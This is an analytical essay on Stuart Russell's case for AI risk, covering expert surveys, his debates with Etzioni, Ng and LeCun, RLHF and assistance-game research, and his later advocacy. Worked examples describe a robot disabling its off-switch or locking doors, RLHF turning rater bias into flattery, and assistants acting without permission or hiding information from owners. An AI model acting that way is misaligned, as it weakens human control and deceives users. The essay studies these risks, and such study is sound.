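AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* includes a question that begins "Stuart Russell summarizes an argument for why highly advanced AI might pose a risk" and then reproduces the core of his 2014 Edge essay, including its reference to King Midas. Respondents said whether the argument pointed at an important problem, how valuable it was to work on that problem at the time, and how hard the problem was compared with others in AI.

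AI Impacts asked the question again in later surveys. Between June and August 2022, it contacted about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences and received 738 responses (17%), according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In October 2023, it expanded the survey to six publication venues, offered everyone $50 and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses (15%). Each person saw only some of the questions, and 1,322 people answered this one, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The published results for 2016 and 2022 don't show how many people answered it.

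| Does the argument point at an important problem? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Yes, moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Yes, very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |

The share calling the problem at least moderately important rose from 70% to 82% and then 86%. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace took the 70% figure as evidence of "broad support" among machine-learning researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. That reading is fair for the premises, but the answers about the value of working on the problem show that it overstates support for the conclusions.

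| How valuable is it to work on this problem today? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less valuable than other problems | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |

Since his conversation with GiveWell in 2014, Russell's practical claim had been that the work had to start now. In 2016, 63% of survey respondents thought this work less valuable than other work in AI. Most of the field therefore agreed that he had found a problem but disagreed with him about what to do. By 2023 the share who thought the work less valuable had fallen to 30%, and 31% thought it more valuable. The share who rated the problem harder than other problems also rose, from a third in 2016 to 57% in both later rounds.

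A respondent can agree that leaving things out of an objective is an important problem without believing in superintelligence. Somebody who has watched a program exploit a bug in its reward function might agree while thinking only about next year's products. The answers are best read as support for the King Midas part of the argument, and there is less support for the rest. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also asked how likely it was that some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. For finding unexpected ways to achieve goals, 82% answered "likely" or "very likely". Taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median answer fell below an even chance.

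The people who replied may also differ from those who didn't. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part in 2023 as the average person contacted. Their views on extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, were close to everyone else's, so their lower participation probably didn't skew that result much. Length of service made more difference, with 58% of all respondents giving such an outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

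### Russell's name in the question

All three survey rounds presented the argument as Russell's. The 2016 questionnaire contains only one version of the question, and AI Impacts used the same wording in 2022 and 2023. Because no group saw the argument without his name, the surveys can't show how many of the same researchers would have agreed with it if it had come from an anonymous author or from Bostrom.

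Small changes of wording had large effects elsewhere in the same surveys, so a well-known name could easily shift an answer by a few points. In 2016, people asked about machines outperforming humans at all tasks gave a 50% chance of it within 45 years, while people asked about all occupations gave the same chance within 122 years.

AI Impacts could easily have tested the effect of Russell's name, since it routinely showed different versions of a question to random groups. In 2023, for example, it tried two descriptions of AI safety research and found no significant difference. If it had removed Russell's name for half of the 1,322 people who answered his question, it could have detected a gap of about five and a half percentage points. The surveys also include an unattributed argument for an intelligence explosion, which begins "Some people have argued the following", but because it is a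 different argument, comparing the two would not isolate the effect of the name.

A weaker check on whether Russell's name affected the answers is to compare them with those to another question in each round, which asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and did not mention him. Just under half of respondents wanted more priority for it in 2016, compared with 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The share rating Russell's problem as very important or higher was 39% in 2016, 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023. Both measures rose by about twenty points between 2016 and 2022, so the trend on the question that named him was not unusual. His name may still have raised agreement by the same amount in every round, which would not have changed the trend.

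In 2023, 55% of the respondents who were asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 54% of those who read Russell's argument rated the problem very important or higher. They may have thought his version much better than the popular one, or they may have trusted him not to have misunderstood. In 2016, 74 people had described the most important misunderstandings. Six mentioned expecting machines to be human-like or sentient, an idea Russell rejects in the first sentence of his passage. But eleven mentioned the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them, which is very close to what he fears.

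### Etzioni's poll

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued in MIT Technology Review that the experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. He was answering Bostrom, whose book relied partly on a poll Bostrom had conducted with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. Etzioni had good reason to distrust the poll, which drew heavily on people at specialised conferences about general AI and its philosophy. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers replied. Bostrom and Müller had warned those hundred in a letter, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025), that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if "nearly everybody" answered.

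Etzioni asked the fellows of the AAAI, the main American AI society, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. Eighty of them (41%) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

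Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale who had worked on the AI Impacts survey, replied with Russell in the same magazine that November. Russell, an AAAI fellow, disclosed that he was one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years". That answer covers both someone who expects superintelligence in 26 years and someone who expects it in a thousand. Respondents could also choose it and still be worried, since Etzioni had not asked about danger.

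Slate Star Codex argued in its 2017 commentary on the AI Impacts survey that a person can expect powerful AI soon and think it will be safe, or expect it late and think preparation urgent. Earlier research had found only a modest correlation between short timelines and high estimates of risk.

So Etzioni's headline did not follow from his data. He had a better argument available. If superintelligence is many decades away, researchers don't know what kind of machine it will be, and their safety work may concern the wrong one. In *Human Compatible* Russell answered objections about timing by asking whether people would think it too soon to act if they knew that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069. This shows that distance in time alone is no reason to wait. But astronomers would know the asteroid's orbit and mass, so engineers could start designing something to deflect it, whereas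 AI researchers in 2016 knew much less about the machine they would need to make safe.

Forecasts have since moved against Etzioni's reading, and "beyond the foreseeable horizon" no longer describes what most researchers expect. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061 in the 2016 round, by 2047 in the 2023 round and by 2042 in a December 2024 round, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. These forecasts are opinions, and the 2024 respondents put the automation of every occupation much later, at 2098.

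Russell had also answered the older poll by Bostrom and Müller. His comment, preserved in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, begins "Current progress is rapid." It is his earliest known writing about his reasons, and it supports his February 2014 statement to GiveWell that the pace of the field had changed his mind.

Etzioni printed comments from some of the fellows, one of whom called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" whose institute existed to find threats to humanity. Nobody could plausibly have said this of Russell, whose textbook many of the fellows had taught from, so their objection to him had to be about his argument.

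### Ng and the population of Mars

By 2015 Russell hoped to make AI safe through inverse reinforcement learning, a technique whose first algorithms he had worked out with Andrew Ng in 2000. Ng saw no need for such a safeguard. In March 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu and among the best-known people in machine learning, he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

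In *Human Compatible*, Russell replied that Ng's comparison was false, because humanity was not moving billions of people to Mars but was already spending enormous sums on making machines more capable. He suggested that a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This is a good reply to the joke, but Ng's serious point was that talk of killer robots distracted from the unemployment machines were about to cause, which universities, companies and governments should be discussing.

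Russell never denied that jobs mattered, and his newspaper article with Hawking had put economic dislocation ahead of superintelligence in its order of dangers. He and Ng disagreed about whether useful work on superintelligence was possible yet. The 2016 survey suggests that most of the field agreed with Ng. Russell's best evidence against him was the off-switch paper, which came out that November and proved something definite about a question people had treated as philosophy. But the result concerned a very small game, and Ng could reasonably have said that it had no bearing on anything his company was building.

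### LeCun and the coffee robot

The most direct exchange took place on Facebook in the autumn of 2019, days before *Human Compatible* came out. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, had just written an article for Scientific American with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans and other social animals evolved that drive because it helped their ancestors survive and breed. LeCun and Zador argued that machines have not evolved this way, so they will not have the drive unless somebody builds it in. Pinker had made the same case on Edge five years earlier.

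Russell answered with a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Like the parcel machine, the robot does best by removing the threat, so its lack of evolved drives doesn't protect people. Yoshua Bengio, who had recently shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, asked LeCun in the thread what he thought of Russell's point.

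LeCun did not dispute the mathematics, but replied that nobody competent would build such a robot. He argued that a designer would put safeguards into the objective from the beginning and keep a way to add new ones when the machine did something unexpected, as people already do to one another with education and laws. He added that even a very clever machine is physically vulnerable, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would beat it, because specialised machines beat general ones.

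A simple example shows what each of them had right. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 10%. If the robot does nothing about the switch, its expected value is 0.9. If it disables the person, its expected value is 1, so it does. If the designer adds LeCun's safeguard, a penalty of 10 for harming anybody, disabling the person is worth −9, and the robot leaves the person alone. But if it can lock the kitchen door without a penalty, its expected value is 1 again, and it locks the door. The designer can add a penalty for locking doors, but the robot may then hide the switch.

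In *Human Compatible* Russell calls this the loophole principle: if a sufficiently intelligent machine has a reason to bring something about, people will generally fail to write prohibitions that stop it. He compares it to tax law, which governments have been revising for thousands of years without closing every gap. The comparison also partly supports LeCun, since governments do collect most of the tax, but they manage it because lawmakers are about as clever as taxpayers and can amend the rules every year. Russell was worried about a machine that is cleverer than the people writing its rules, and whose rules they could not amend because its fixed objective gives it a reason to stop them.

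By the end, LeCun and Russell were closer than their tone suggested. Both thought a machine with a single fixed objective and no safeguards would be a terrible design. LeCun expected ordinary engineering to prevent it, with designers correcting faults as they appear, as they have with aircraft. Russell thought the field's whole method consisted of building such machines, and that the first serious fault in a capable enough one might be impossible to correct. Which of them is right depends on whether the early failures of such machines will be small and visible, which neither a toy problem nor an analogy with aircraft can settle.

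### Evidence that his standing mattered

Russell's reputation got him a hearing from people who had ignored or mocked others with similar views, but it couldn't win him the argument with LeCun, who had at least as much standing in the field and more in deep learning, its fastest-advancing area.

The clearest testimony comes from Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on probabilistic reasoning that takes up much of Russell and Norvig's textbook. In the publisher's advance praise for *Human Compatible*, Pearl wrote that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns", and he contrasted Russell, as a leading authority on AI, with "outside alarmists and futurists". Publishers request such comments and expect praise, but Pearl did not have to say that he had changed his mind or give Russell's standing as part of the reason. Bengio also called the book essential reading.

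The design of the 2016 survey also suggests that Russell's standing mattered. Grace and her colleague John Salvatier gave their affiliation as MIRI, whose co-founder Yudkowsky had been writing about these dangers for more than a decade, and Bostrom had inspired the project. They had several versions of the argument to choose from, and they presented Russell's to the machine-learning community. They may have chosen it only because it was short, but it seems more likely that they also expected researchers to take it seriously from him.

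Russell's standing also helped in practical ways. He had recruited AI researchers for the Puerto Rico conference who did not know most of its other organisers, and his funder cited his reputation as a reason for funding a centre. The centre also drew more applicants to Berkeley, though some, like Rohin Shah, were already convinced that the problem mattered and mainly gained a place to work on it.

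His professional societies were slower to accept his argument. According to Russell, an AAAI panel decided in 2009 that long-term worries about AI were premature. In February 2020 he gave an invited lecture at the AAAI's annual conference, titled "How Not to Destroy the World with AI". In 2022 the IJCAI, the main international AI conference, gave him its Award for Research Excellence, which honours a whole career. In 2025 the AAAI gave him its award for AI that benefits humanity, citing his work on provably beneficial AI and his part in creating the field of AI safety. These honours show that the subject had become respectable, but they came after most of the change and can't have caused it.

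Because the textbook is so widely used, its fourth edition may yet prove to be Russell's most effective use of his position. But it came out only in 2020, and researchers qualified for the 2022 survey by having published papers, so few of them can have learned AI from that edition.

### Other explanations

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the warnings from Hawking and Musk appeared between 2014 and March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The first AI Impacts survey began two months later, so it has no baseline from before these events and can't be used to separate Russell's influence from theirs.

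The poll by Bostrom and Müller offers a rough baseline. The 29 highly cited researchers who answered it gave, on average, a 21% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. In 2016, a different group, given a stricter definition of the technology, put the chance at 23% on average. These figures show little sign that Russell's public campaign of 2014 and 2015 alarmed the field. He had said that embarrassment kept researchers quiet, so he may have had more effect on whether they would discuss the danger than on how large they thought it was.

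Most of the growth in support for safety research came later. In a 2019 survey, 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, which is easier to support than research on human extinction. Even so, much of the increase since 2016 had probably happened before *Human Compatible* could have had any effect, and three years before ChatGPT, so the language models of 2022 and 2023 can't have caused it. ChatGPT can't have influenced the answers to Russell's question in 2022 either, because that round closed in August and ChatGPT came out in November.

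Between 2022 and 2023, the share of survey respondents who placed Russell's problem among the most important in the field fell from 21% to 13%. Even if only 150 people answered the question in 2022, chance would seldom produce a drop that large. The wider range of venues in the 2023 survey might account for some of it, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion. Perhaps the sudden arrival of useful chatbots gave people more problems to worry about, such as deepfakes, which 86% considered a substantial or extreme concern. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable was 5% in both years and 10% in the December 2024 round.

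Bengio endorsed Russell's book in 2019 and had pressed LeCun to answer its central argument, yet by his own account he turned his research towards safety only in 2023, after using ChatGPT. Russell had persuaded him that the argument was good, but Bengio did not yet believe it might apply within his lifetime, and no textbook author could have convinced him of that. Hinton, who had never been part of Russell's circle, gave a similar reason when he left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI.

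A field's views can also change as new people join it. Thousands of the people eligible for the later surveys had entered machine learning after the open letter of 2015, when worrying about AI was no longer unusual. The surveys don't show how much of the shift came from researchers who changed their minds and how much from newcomers who had never held the old view. Russell's part in making the subject respectable would have contributed to the shift in either case.

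### Attention without adoption

Some of the people who took the danger most seriously took little interest in Russell's solution. Paul Christiano, who led work on alignment at OpenAI, had argued in a blog post, "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", that nobody knew how to extract a person's values even from a complete record of what they would do in every situation, because that requires a good model of their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a version of this. Christiano took a more direct route in 2017, when he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare pairs of short video clips of a machine's behaviour, fitted a reward function to the comparisons and trained the machine to score highly on it.

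AI companies later used this method for their chatbots. It draws partly on the same idea as inverse reinforcement learning, since designers infer the objective from people's choices. But they optimise the chatbot against a fixed estimate of that objective, and after training it has no explicit uncertainty about what its users want. By Russell's definition, this is the standard model with a learned objective.

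## Assistance games and Russell's position since 2021

Christiano's method of learning from people's comparisons is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Russell thinks it teaches machines to please people rather than help them. His group at Berkeley has tried to show that assistance games are a practical alternative. The group has also found cases in which a machine that plays an assistance game perfectly would avoid being switched off or hide things from its owner.

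### How a company trains a chatbot

Engineers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. At this stage it may continue a question with more questions, so people write sample answers and the engineers train the model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In the usual procedure, described in *History-Aware Cross-Attention Reinforcement* (2025), the model then writes several answers to the same prompt, people judge them, and the engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted scores.

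The reward model usually rests on a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is the rule from the coffee and tea example, where an option worth 1 more than the other is chosen 73% of the time. RLHF therefore models a rater the way inverse reinforcement learning models a coffee drinker, as someone who usually but not always picks the option they value more.

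In the last step the engineers maximise the average score minus a penalty equal to λ times a measure of how far the chatbot's answers have drifted from those it gave before. They need the penalty because the reward model was trained on only some kinds of answer and may give a high score to a bad answer of another kind. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this problem under the name reward overoptimisation.

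The procedure can turn raters' mild preference for praise into near-constant flattery. In a made-up example, a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the chatbot is at first equally likely to praise it or point out the flaw. Raters prefer the praise 60% of the time, so its score is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. For a single prompt, the best policy multiplies the original odds of praise by *e* raised to this difference divided by λ. With λ at 1, the chatbot praises the plan 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference. With λ at 0.1, the odds of praise are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it praises the plan 98% of the time.

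In the 2026 interview with ERR, Russell said that chatbots tend to flatter because their training rewards the answers people expect, even when these are false. His remedy is a machine that is never quite certain of its objective and acts for everybody, not only for its user. His criticism is well founded where people judge answers by how they look, but has less force where a program can check the result, as it can for many mathematical and coding tasks. Companies now also train models on such tasks. This training doesn't reward pleasing the user, though Russell could still object that a machine trained to pass tests has a fixed objective.

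### What an assistance game changes

In an assistance game, nobody grades the machine's answers, because the person is the other player. The table compares the two methods.

| | RLHF | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine maximises | A learned prediction of people's ratings | The person's own reward, which it cannot see |
| The person's part | Judge of finished answers | Second player, who acts and can correct |
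| Uncertainty in use | None that is explicit | Probabilities for each objective, revised with each action |
| Usual span | One answer | The whole interaction |
| What engineers must model | How raters compare answers | How people act, including in response to the machine |

If a user asks for "a short speech for Saturday", a chatbot scored on a single answer does best by writing a speech that most raters would like. In an assistance game, it does better by first asking whether the speech is for a wedding or a funeral, because the whole conversation counts and a wrong guess is worse than an extra question.

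The two approaches still have much in common, and both go wrong if their assumptions about how people choose are wrong. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as one way of solving an assistance game, which would mean that companies already use a crude version of Russell's method.

### Building houses in Minecraft

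Until 2025, the main practical objection to assistance games was that nobody had solved a large one. Earlier experiments had used fewer than twenty possible objectives. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, used a version of the building game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house and builds it in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, while an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. There are more than 10^400 possible plans. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block either places and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

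Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method also used to train chatbots, and the assistant learned to do almost nothing because of how it was scored. A block that is right with probability *p* scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so building raises the expected score only when the assistant is right more than half the time, which it hardly ever is early in training. The best of several modified versions built 7% of the house. One modification rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from building, which happens to illustrate Russell's point about objectives.

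Their own program, AssistanceZero, works out the person's plan separately from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which looks ahead by simulating sequences of moves using the rules and win conditions it is given. AssistanceZero isn't given the person's plan or next action, so its network also predicts both, and the search uses those predictions.

To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated person. Simulated people who built almost perfectly predicted real players poorly, finished far too fast, and produced the worst assistants. The model that worked best combined some planning with imitation of real players, based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. This result also matters for the theory, because the early papers mostly assumed a person who is at least roughly rational.

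Laidlaw and colleagues then compared the assistant with two others. One worked like an autocomplete tool, acting when it could confidently predict the person's next move. The other was fine-tuned with supervised learning on the recorded moves of an expert human helper. Each worked with the simulated person on houses it had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of house built by the assistant |
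|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people also took part. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once each alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order of the last four varied, and participants were not told which helper was which. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness 1.7, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

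The study doesn't include full RLHF, the method Laidlaw and colleagues hope to replace. They explain that raters could hardly judge single moves in the game, such as a step to the left. That is a fair reason, but without the comparison the study can't show that assistance games beat RLHF. The fine-tuned assistant was also a weak comparison, because it learned from only about nine sessions of expert help, while companies have enormous numbers of examples. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant trained with an assistance game started with roughly correct assumptions. Carey's and Yudkowsky's objections concern machines whose assumptions are wrong, which the experiment doesn't test. The results support Russell's claim that machines built on assistance games can be useful, which critics had good reason to doubt, but have little bearing on whether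 such machines would stay under control.

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a chatbot in this way. Each message would be a move in the game. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed it. Fooling the simulated user would bring no reward, so the chatbot would have less reason to deceive. But the chatbot would then be trained to satisfy the judge, and it could learn to do so in ways no real user would want. For programming, they suggest using hidden tests as the judge, which are harder to fool but cover only what the test writers thought of.

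No leading AI company has announced that it trains its main models as assistance games. Researchers are adopting some elements of the approach without the theory. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) argues that standard RLHF produces passive chatbots that give answers away because it rewards help within a single turn. Its tutor is instead rewarded over a whole conversation with a simulated student who makes genuine mistakes. This adds a second player and a longer time span, but the designers still choose the objective.

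### How well two learners can do

Experiments aren't enough for Russell's larger aim of machines that are provably beneficial. In July 2026 he and four Berkeley colleagues published the first efficient learning methods for assistance games that come with a guarantee. Their paper, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), studies a game that a person and an assistant play many times, with the person moving first in each round.

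A plan for the pair sets what the person does for each preference and how the assistant responds to each action. With ten preferences and five possible actions for each player, there are 5^10 × 5^5 such plans, about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found methods that avoid checking them all. Over time, the pair's total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed plan would have earned. The researchers also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false. Halving the average shortfall from that 63% benchmark takes about 16 times as many rounds, or 4 times as many if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand.

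This is an advance, but it is weaker than the theorem in Russell's TED talk, which assumed that the pair finds the best plan. If a person working alone would earn 80% of the best possible total, a 63% guarantee does not rule out the assistant leaving her with less.

Like the 2016 theorem, the guarantee depends on the person following a prescribed method. It also assumes that the person's preferences, though they may change from round to round, don't change in response to earlier interactions. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover Russell's worry that recommendation algorithms change their users' preferences.

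*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes another difficulty in modelling the person. What the machine can learn from a person's action depends on what the person would have done with other objectives. For example, making one paperclip and one staple is informative only because someone who strongly preferred staples would have made two staples. The person's best action in turn depends on what the machine already believes, so engineers can't model the person or the machine separately.

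### When a machine shouldn't wait

In the original off-switch game, a perfectly rational person knows everything that matters, and the machine has good reason to leave the switch alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell wrote with five co-authors, drops the assumption that the person knows everything. In one example, an assistant is about to delete some files for its owner. The owner knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system. The assistant doesn't, but it can tell which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

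| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the owner must decide knowing only her own version. If she has the old one, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has the new one, it is worth 2, so she agrees. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average. A better plan is for the assistant to run old-version code at once, which is worth 1 on average, and ask only about new-version code. The owner then agrees only if she has the new version, which is worth 2.5 on average. This plan averages 1.75 overall, more than any other. The best possible assistant therefore acts without permission half the time, even though its owner is perfectly rational and it wants exactly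 what she wants.

If the assistant could ask her which version she has, the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever one side can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely make all the decisions. But they prove that limited communication can weaken human control, because in some games a short message leads the assistant to defer less often. The same can happen when the owner learns more or the assistant knows less. They conclude that simple measures to make a machine defer may backfire.

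The result is awkward for Russell's programme because a very capable machine is the one most likely to know things its owner doesn't. When it acted without asking, she couldn't tell whether it was serving her well or had the wrong objective. The model rules out a wrong objective by assuming that the machine and its owner share the same one. It also assumes a single decision and that asking has no drawback.

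### When a machine should hide something

Emmons and colleagues asked whether an assistant that shares its owner's goals would ever reduce what she can see. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects on the world but left her better informed. They found three reasons for such an assistant to interfere.

An assistant may have three reasons to hide information from a person. It may know something and have no better way to pass it on, so it hides one thing to tell her something about another. It may also learn what she wants by seeing how she chooses with less information, if she takes whatever looks best at the time. This reason disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences. The third reason, and the most troubling, arises when the person makes mistakes.

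Suppose hotel A is better for a traveller than hotel B by either 1 or 9, with equal probability, and she chooses by the same rule as the coffee drinker. If she learns the size of the gap, she picks A 73% of the time when it is 1 and almost always when it is 9, for an average gain of 4.86 over booking B. If the assistant hides the size of the gap, she goes by the average of 5, picks A 99% of the time and gains 4.97 on average. An assistant that acts only in her interest will therefore hide the information.

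Emmons and colleagues don't call this deception, because someone who knows the assistant's policy can allow for it and will be less certain but not mistaken. They also prove that there is always a best plan in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. But real users rarely know a machine's policy, and the traveller may want the information for its own sake. Counting her wish to be informed as part of her objective would fix the example, but a designer would have to think of it, and Russell says designers lack that kind of foresight.

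The research made assistance games look more feasible, and also showed that a machine that plays them well can do things people would find alarming. Russell co-authored papers of both kinds.

### Lectures, letters and hearings

In late 2021 Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks, under the title *Living with Artificial Intelligence*. The title of the first lecture, "The Biggest Event in Human History", came from the line he had used since Dulwich. The others covered weapons, the economy and how to keep control of machines.

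After ChatGPT came out, Russell moved from asking for research to asking for restrictions. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No major company stopped. Elon Musk also signed while he was starting his own AI company, as Punto Informatico's *L'unico esperto AI di Musk al processo avverte sui pericoli dell'AGI* points out. In May Russell and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Russell told CNN (2023) that nobody could tell whether large language models were safe: "We don't know if they reason". He wanted researchers to rebuild AI on a different foundation.

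That July he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. He asked for a regulatory agency, for a switch that would shut off any system that copied itself or broke into other computers, and for the power to remove such systems from the market. In 2014 he had called regulating basic research infeasible and misdirected. The two positions are compatible, since he was now talking about regulating products, and no AI products had given him reason to worry in 2014.

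He also became president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI. Its name combines the concerns of two groups that often disagree, people who worry about losing control of machines and people who worry about present harms such as discrimination.

### The witness in Oakland

In the spring of 2026 Russell testified for Musk, who had sued OpenAI for abandoning its promise to remain a non-profit. He was Musk's only expert witness on the technology. According to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), he charged $5,000 an hour.

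OpenAI had tried to keep Russell's evidence out of the trial. Its lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views dystopian, speculative and alarmist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a group that campaigns against OpenAI's conduct, replied that Altman had signed the same statement on extinction as Russell, and that OpenAI's charter warned of a race without enough time for safety. This shows that OpenAI was inconsistent, but not that Russell's evidence belonged in the case. The judge told the lawyers that the trial was not about whether AI had damaged humanity, and she did not let Russell discuss the most extreme risks.

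He was left to testify about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, chatbot users who develop psychosis, and the AI race. He told the jury that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that surpasses people at many tasks, would gain a large and growing lead. OpenAI's lawyers established in cross-examination that he was not assessing the company's structure or its particular safety policies. That limited his usefulness to Musk, since the central question was whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The jury rejected the lawsuit, as Tabios (2026) reported on 19 May in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict is very little evidence for or against Russell's views on AI. Critics can easily point to his fee, but he had held those views for more than ten years before anyone paid him to state them in court.

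### "Alignment" and whose values

In early October 2026 Russell said on a programme by the technology news site The Information that he regretted using the term "alignment" in 2014. The occasion was OpenAI's decision not to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns about its goals. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the interview, he said people now think the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, and he called that unattainable. He also rejected the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it running.

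Russell had given much the same reason for his view of the word "alignment" in 2019. Since then, companies had made it the name of a department and a stage in production. Most people in those departments would probably agree with him that perfection is out of reach, and would say they are trying to get close. Russell's answer is that getting close is the wrong goal, because a machine that is almost right and completely confident won't accept correction.

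Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, had already challenged Russell over the word, arguing that there is no universal agreement on the good life for machines to align with. Gardels printed Russell's reply in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell said that nobody he knew in the field wanted to install one set of values. He said a machine could learn a separate model of each person's preferences and maximise the sum. If an action affected only Chinese people, the machine would go by their preferences, and if it affected only Americans, by theirs. Where the two conflicted, Russell said, somebody would have to make a trade-off, whether a machine, the United Nations or God.

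This answers the charge that he wants to impose one culture's morals, but not Gardels's deeper point. People who disagree about the good life also disagree about how to weigh one person's preferences against another's, and adding preferences up is itself a contested moral view. Russell also said that a right to life outweighs, "every time", a religious belief that requires killing. Adding up preferences doesn't guarantee that, just as it doesn't protect someone whose humiliation is popular, so he was introducing a sensible rule of his own.

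### Proof before release

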